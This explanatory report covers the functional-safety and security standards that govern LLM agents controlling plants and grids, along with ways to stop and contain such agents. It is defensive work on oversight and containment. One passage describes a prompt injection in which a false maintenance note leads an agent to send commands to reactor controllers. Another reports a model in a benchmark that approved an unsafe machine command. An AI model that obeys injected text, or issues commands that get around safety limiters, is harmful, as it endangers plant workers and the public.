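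*A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, a guest column in Water Online, says the main test of whether a utility can stop an agent is whether the stop command reaches every pending task. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky (2026) also recommends that network operators cap what an agent can do without a person's approval. These are opinion pieces, but the advice is sound, because a cap limits the damage even if the stop command doesn't arrive.

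Revoking the agent's login is a good way to block commands that have not yet reached the equipment, since the equipment will refuse them wherever they come from. It can also block the cleanup if the undo program uses the same login, so that program should have its own. Commands already stored on a device must be cancelled separately.

Cancelling every queued command can also be a mistake. If the 02:00 command opened a valve and the 03:00 command would close it, an operator who cancels the whole queue at 02:30 leaves the valve open. Somebody has to check which queued commands would finish a change that has already begun.

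If an administrator forcibly ends an agent's NETCONF session during a confirmed commit, the router automatically restores the earlier configuration. It does not reverse changes that the agent had already made permanent.

### Returning to manual operation

After stopping an agent, people may have to do its work by hand. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours (reported in The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). Although the figure comes from a report about cyberattacks and does not measure recovery from an agent's mistakes, it suggests that many plants could not run for long without their automation.

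An agent may make this worse if operators lose practice while it runs the system. The agent may also have been doing more work than people can take over. In the earlier example of 40 office floors, one person could not carefully choose 160 setpoints an hour. A realistic fallback would be a fixed schedule for every floor, which wastes some energy but keeps people comfortable.

The person who takes over also needs to know what the agent has changed, which commands have yet to run, and which readings to trust. An operator who sees a half-open valve cannot tell from its position whether the agent left it that way on purpose. A log stored outside the agent's system would let the operator find out even when the agent is unavailable, provided the operator can reach the log during a network failure.

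Practising recovery matters as much as documenting it. Facebook credits its fairly smooth restart to regular drills in which engineers took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, but it had never simulated losing its entire backbone, which is what happened. An operator who relies on an agent could run similar drills by switching the agent off without warning during a quiet shift, with the ordinary safety systems still active, and timing how long people take to regain control.

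## How safety and security standards apply

A company that connects an agent to a chemical plant or a power grid usually has to meet safety and security standards. Safety standards deal mainly with equipment failures, and security standards deal mainly with attacks. Most of these standards are older than language-model agents and rarely mention them, but still apply to the equipment an agent controls.

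Take a chemical reactor that could burst above 90°C. An agent adjusts the temperature setpoint to save energy, and an ordinary controller holds the temperature there. A separate protection system closes the feed valve if the reactor gets too hot.

### From a hazard to a reliability target

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system responding correctly. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. Both start with a hazard analysis, in which engineers work out what could go wrong, how often and how badly. In HAZOP, a common method, they consider deviations in each quantity in the process, such as more, less, none or reverse.

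A HAZOP works fairly well for an agent because it starts from the deviation rather than its cause. "More temperature" is dangerous whether it comes from a stuck valve or a misread manual. Combinations of deviations are harder to cover because a HAZOP mostly considers one at a time. If an agent can write ten settings and each may be too low, right or too high, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. An agent might get all ten settings wrong at once, which a stuck valve would rarely cause. This is a good reason to let an agent write only a few settings.

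The engineers then set a reliability target for each protective function. Suppose they can accept a burst reactor once in 2,000 years, and the temperature gets out of hand once in ten years. Each such occasion is a demand on the protection system, which may fail on at most this share of demands:

(1/2,000) / (1/10) = 0.005

IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), and 0.005 falls in SIL 2. If the agent's setpoints push the reactor to its limit once a year, the target becomes 0.0005, which is SIL 3. The plant now needs a protection system that is ten times as reliable, even though the agent has not changed the existing one. If nobody repeats the calculation, the expected rate of accidents rises to one in 200 years.

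Under IEC 61511, unless an ordinary control system itself meets the standard, engineers may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). If they count it as a layer of protection, they may claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk. An agent that usually notices overheating early may be useful, but it is hard to see how it could justify a larger claim.

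### Separating protection from ordinary control

IEC 61511 requires the traditional separation of protection from ordinary control, so the agent may write the reactor's temperature setpoint but cannot change the temperature at which the feed valve closes.

An agent can indirectly break the separation between control and safety systems. If engineers program both systems from one workstation, an agent that can operate it can reach both. Technicians also temporarily switch off a protective function when they test its sensors. An agent that approves these bypasses has a part in the safety function, even if its official job is to schedule maintenance.

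### What counts as a change

IEC 61511 requires a safety impact analysis and authorisation before anyone modifies a protection system. Plants commonly apply a similar procedure to other important changes. This procedure does not suit an agent that changes a setpoint every few minutes, because no committee can review hundreds of changes a day.

A practical solution is for engineers to analyse a range of setpoints once. If they show that every setpoint from 60 to 80°C is acceptable at any permitted rate of change, the agent can move the setpoint within that range without a new review. Changing the range or the agent's tools, prompt or model still requires a new review.

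The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from a British engineering institution, similarly recommends configuration control over data, AI algorithms and third-party code as well as ordinary hardware and software. This is difficult when a vendor hosts the model, because the vendor may update it without telling the plant or retire it after a few years, while the reactor may run for decades. An operator should at least specify the model version in the contract and treat a replacement as a modification.

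### How much testing would be enough

A short failure-free record is also weak evidence that a protective function is reliable. To show with 95% confidence that the function fails dangerously on less than a fraction p of demands, engineers need about 3/p independent demands without a failure.

The table applies this to the upper end of each SIL, so it shows the least evidence needed to reach that level. The last two columns are for functions that work continuously, such as a speed limiter on a motor.

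| SIL | Dangerous failures per demand | Failure-free demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free operation needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

At one demand a year, collecting the evidence for SIL 3 from the reactor would take 3,000 years. A single failure would raise the number of demands required from 3,000 to about 4,700. Simulation can produce demands much faster, but they have to resemble real ones and be independent of one another. Testing 3,000 versions of the same pump failure would provide little evidence about how the system handles a blocked pipe.

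Conventional software has the same problem. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the software part of the next edition of IEC 61508, states that engineers cannot generally put a probability on systematic failures, which come from design mistakes rather than worn parts. However, a developer that meets all the standard's requirements may claim that the function has reached its target. The SIL of conventional software therefore depends largely on how people specify, write and check it.

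This route is difficult for a language model because its developers train it on data rather than write its behaviour from a specification. IET describes a gap between the techniques used to build AI and those that safety standards recommend, which developers have to fill with alternative safety arguments. A statistical argument is constrained by the numbers in the table.

### Why a new model or prompt weakens the evidence

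Tests of an agent are tests of one model with one prompt and one set of tools. Suppose an agent has passed 3,000 independent tests, so its failure probability is probably below 0.001, and the vendor then updates the model. Let d be the probability that the two versions act differently on a random demand. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two differ, so

p(new) ≤ p(old) + d

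If the two versions of the model differ on 1 demand in 100, the old tests show only that the new version's probability of failure is below about 0.011. That supports SIL 1 instead of SIL 3, even though the new version may well be better. To support SIL 3 again, engineers would have to repeat the tests or replay thousands of old cases to show that the two versions almost never differ.

An edited prompt has the same effect. In the simulated office described earlier, adding a limit on carbon dioxide may have changed how much fresh air the model supplied. An agent that saves notes from each job and reads them before the next repeatedly changes its own prompt. Freezing those notes would be safer for any task that relies on earlier test results.

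### Why benchmark errors are not dangerous-failure rates

A benchmark's error rate usually includes every wrong answer, while a safety integrity level (SIL) covers only failures that leave a hazard uncontrolled. The test by Taukoor and colleagues, in which models allowed or denied commands to machines, shows the difference. When Mistral Small had the rules and the machine's current state, it judged 48 of 50 cases correctly, an error rate of 4%. One of its two errors was refusing a safe command, which would only annoy the operator, and the other was allowing an unsafe command.

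The test included 33 unsafe commands, so the dangerous-failure rate was 1 in 33. With so few cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about 14%, which is too high even for SIL 1. This bound also assumes that the cases were a random sample of the dangerous moments in a plant, which they were not.

Pass rates on the network benchmarks are also hard to convert into dangerous-failure rates, because a harmless mistake counts the same as a disastrous one.

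For an agent that issues commands, an estimate of the danger needs at least three numbers:

dangerous commands = commands issued × share that are wrong × share of wrong commands that are dangerous

If an agent issues 200 commands a day, 2% are wrong, and 1 in 1,000 wrong commands would overheat the reactor, the agent would issue 0.004 dangerous commands a day, or about three every two years. A benchmark might provide the 2% error rate if its tasks resemble the plant's. The 1-in-1,000 figure depends on the plant and on how the model errs, and it may be much higher during an emergency than during normal operation.

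### What IEC 61508 says about AI

The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, barely mentions AI. A table in the standard labels "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended", which applies only to AI that corrects faults in a safety-related system. A developer may still use this technique after justifying it to the assessor. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chip maker's blog post, interprets the standard too broadly, as recommending against any use of AI above SIL 1.

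KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standardisation, gives a fairer summary in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*: the standard contains no usable information on how to deal with AI. Safety experts therefore worked with AI experts on a separate technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469

The Bureau of Indian Standards has reprinted the report unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report sorts uses of AI into levels by their effect on safety. The examples below apply these levels to language models.

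| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Can make automated decisions in a safety-related system | A model decides when to close the reactor's feed valve |
| A2 | Works in a safety-related system but makes no automated decisions | A model reports that a protection sensor seems faulty |
| B1 and B2 | Helps develop a safety-related system | A model drafts the code for an interlock |
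| C | Is not part of a safety function but can affect it indirectly | An agent changes the reactor's setpoint, and so how often the protection has to act |
| D | Cannot affect a safety function, because of separation and control of its behaviour | An agent summarises data exported from the plant |

TR 5469 also sorts the technology into three classes. Developers can build and review class I technology under existing safety standards. For class II, those standards cover only part of the work, but additional methods can cover the rest. For class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. According to the report, deep-learning models are more likely to belong to class II or III than to class I. The report does not classify language models, but a large general-purpose one seems to belong in class III, since nobody can specify everything it should do or verify that it does so.

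If this is right, it rules out a model that decides when to close the feed valve, and apparently also the agent that only adjusts the setpoint, because the report identifies no methods that would reduce the risk of class III technology enough at any level from A1 to C. At level D, ordinary safety methods are enough for every class.

An operator can therefore try to move the agent from level C to level D. Separation alone is not enough for the reactor, because the setpoint affects the temperature. The operator also has to control the agent's behaviour, for example with a limiter that keeps every setpoint in a range that places no more demands on the protection system than before.

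Relying on a human supervisor is a weaker solution. TR 5469 warns that a person in the loop may not reduce the risk enough and can add to it. In its example, an automated car slows down on black ice. The driver does not see the ice, cannot understand why the car has slowed, and takes over.

The report also recommends that developers decide in advance which events could require changing a model and how to respond to each. After a change, they should recheck the altered software and everything it affects, and possibly the whole system.

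### The next edition and ISO/IEC TS 22440

A third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. Voting on the final text of Part 1, the general requirements, closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the whole edition.

The new Part 1 clarifies how AI fits within its scope but refers readers elsewhere for guidance instead of setting detailed rules. The 2025 draft of Part 3, on software, does much the same.

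The drafts are inconsistent about which AI they cover. BSI, the British standards body, published the draft scopes under the standard's own title. Part 1 applies to class I technology, and to class II together with a new specification called ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft for Part 3 also names class III. Unless the final text resolves this, developers and assessors could disagree about whether a language model is in scope.

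A note in the draft of Part 1 could also mislead buyers. It allows hardware to have a SIL whatever class of algorithm it runs, including class III. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 3 computer with a language model on it. The rating would cover how reliably the computer runs the model, but not whether the model's commands are safe.

TS 22440 is meant to turn the ideas in TR 5469 into requirements. Part 1, as summarised in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, covers three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that guards AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps to design or verify a safety function. Developers would use it alongside the existing standards. It is unclear when all the parts will be ready. Part 3, a set of worked examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

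### The guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, CISA and its partners published guidance specifically on AI in operational technology. They warn against using language models for safety decisions, as quoted earlier, because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can make up plausible but false information.

The warning covers only functional safety, because that is what "safety" always means in this guidance. It clearly applies to a model that decides whether the reactor's feed valve should close, and less clearly to an agent that chooses between setpoints of 70 and 72°C when both are harmless. But if the agent could choose a dangerous setpoint, such as 95°C, and nothing else would stop it, choosing the setpoint would be a safety decision too.

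CISA's guidance on human oversight distinguishes AI systems that give advice from those that act. When a system only makes recommendations, the operator can review them under the plant's existing change procedure. When it directly influences control, problems can escalate before anybody notices. If it also updates the control logic, the agencies want a person to be brought in based on safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state. People remain responsible for functional safety in every case.

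The advice on failsafes is the most practical part:

- Any process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.
- Operators should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance may become before this happens.
- Safety and emergency procedures should cover the new ways in which the system can fail, including how to bypass or replace the AI.
- Contracts with vendors should specify when the operator can switch AI features off.

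The agencies also recommend testing in stages, first on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic systems with real hardware, and only then in production. Before testing, an operator should consider whether an established technology would meet the need. For the reactor, a conventional optimiser might save as much energy as the agent.

The guidance is sensible but general. It sets no failure rate, response time or number of tests, so two plants could follow it and still have very different levels of risk. It is also voluntary. CISA acknowledges that existing AI standards mostly concern office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure.

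### Zones, conduits and security levels

The draft of IEC 61508 that BSI published requires engineers to consider malicious acts in the hazard analysis, but refers them to IEC 62443 for security requirements. For an agent, the hazard analysis should include prompt injection.

Under IEC 62443, operators divide a plant into zones, groups of equipment with similar security needs. Zones communicate only through conduits, controlled paths such as a link through a firewall. The reactor's protection system might be in one zone, its ordinary controllers in another and the agent in a third. The operator then chooses a target security level for each zone and conduit, based on the kind of attacker it should withstand.

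| Security level | Protects against |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems |
| 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extensive resources and high motivation |

A security level describes how capable an attacker must be to defeat a system's protections, unlike a safety integrity level (SIL), which describes how often a safety function fails, so a very reliable controller can still have poor security.

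The confused deputy problem makes the levels harder to apply, because an attacker can use the agent's knowledge as well as its access. A false maintenance note from someone who knows nothing about reactors could lead the agent to send a well-formed command through a conduit that allows such traffic. A level 2 attacker could therefore reach the controllers even if the equipment in their zone was built for level 3.

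It would therefore be safer to treat the agent's zone as one that an attacker may control. The conduit to the controllers should check both the value in each command and its source. If the model runs in a vendor's cloud, the link to the vendor is another conduit and needs the same care, because text returned over it can become a command. CISA adds that logs should record the AI under a different identity from people and other machines. Giving the agent its own login makes this easy.

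### Configuration changes on the US grid

In the United States, security standards for the main power grid are mandatory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes these Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and one of them, CIP-010, covers configuration changes.

For its more important systems, a utility must keep a baseline, which is a record of each system's operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches. Under CIP-010-4, a change that departs from the baseline involves these steps:

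1. The utility authorises and documents the change.
2. It works out beforehand which security controls the change could affect.
3. It checks afterwards that those controls still work, and records the result.
4. It updates the baseline within 30 days.

For the systems with the highest potential impact, such as large control centres, the utility must also test the change before making it, where technically feasible. It must check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

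An agent that installs a patch or opens a network port on one of these systems would trigger these duties. The agent could prepare much of the paperwork, but the utility would still be responsible for authorising the change. If agents proposed many such changes, the people approving them could tire and review them less carefully.

An agent that opens a circuit breaker or lowers a generator's output usually would not trigger CIP-010's change-management requirements, because ordinary operating commands do not alter the baseline configuration. A utility could therefore comply fully with CIP-010 while its agent issued harmful commands, so compliance is not evidence that the agent runs the grid well. Other reliability rules govern how operators run the grid.

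The agent's own computer may come under the CIP standards too, if its failure or misuse could disturb the grid within 15 minutes. The utility would then need to know what software is on it. This could be difficult if the model runs elsewhere and the vendor can change it at any time.

### European rules

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Their providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Organisations that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them.

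Whether an agent is high-risk can depend on whether it counts as a "safety component". The Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people's health and safety, or property. An agent that controls pressure in a water main could therefore qualify, even if its purpose is to save energy. But the Act's preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people and are not necessary for it to function. One of its examples is a system that monitors water pressure. An agent that controls the pumps would fit the definition better than the preamble, so its status is uncertain. An agent that sets the temperature in an ordinary office would probably not be high-risk on this ground.

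The starting date has also been uncertain. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Operators should check the Act's current consolidated text before relying on these dates.

The Machinery Regulation covers industrial machines, including many that an agent might control, and is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partially "self-evolving behaviour". A model that developers freeze after training may not count as self-evolving, so it is unclear how many language-model systems the requirement would cover.

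The regulation may affect agents more through its rule on substantial modifications. Someone who alters a machine, physically or digitally, in a way its manufacturer did not plan can take on the manufacturer's legal duties if the change creates a hazard that needs new protective measures. A factory that gives an agent write access to an old machine could therefore become responsible for showing that the whole machine is safe.

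### Keep the agent outside, or certify a system around it

One conclusion operators can draw from these standards is to keep agents out of safety functions altogether. An agent may still take part in ordinary control, but the hazard analysis assumes that it can issue any command its access permits. This is the most natural reading of CISA's warning and of level D in TR 5469. The main advantage is that nobody has to prove how reliable the model is, so the operator can replace it without losing years of evidence.

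This approach is weak because an agent can be formally outside the protection system and still affect safety, as the reactor's rising demand rate shows. It also relies on a separate protection system. A chemical plant normally has one, but a telephone network that carries emergency calls may have nothing comparable to a valve that shuts by itself.

The other approach is to certify a bounded system that contains the agent. TR 5469 describes using a conventional safety function to calculate the acceptable range of outputs and restrict the AI to it. This resembles runtime assurance, except that the safety function limits every command instead of intervening only when a problem arises. For the reactor, the certificate would cover the limiter, its sensors and the fallback controller. The model could output any setpoint, but only acceptable ones would reach the equipment.

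This could let agents do more valuable work close to a plant's limits, but the limiter is hard to design. If its range is fixed and narrow, the AI may just copy the limiter, according to the report, leaving little reason to use the AI. If the range varies with the state of the process, the agent has more freedom, but engineers have to show that the limiter's calculation is right in every state and repeat some of this work whenever the plant changes.

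Neither approach assigns the language model a safety integrity level (SIL). In both, the safety argument has to hold even if the model issues its worst permitted command at the worst possible moment. A vendor who offers to certify the model's judgment would need either thousands of failure-free demands for each version or a method that was not in TR 5469 as of 2024.

For the reactor, it seems best to combine the two. The protection system should stay entirely out of the agent's reach, and a conventional limiter should hold the setpoint between 60 and 80°C so that the agent does not create extra demands on the protection system. If the operator later wants to run the reactor hotter, engineers should repeat the hazard analysis before widening the range, however well the agent has performed at lower temperatures.
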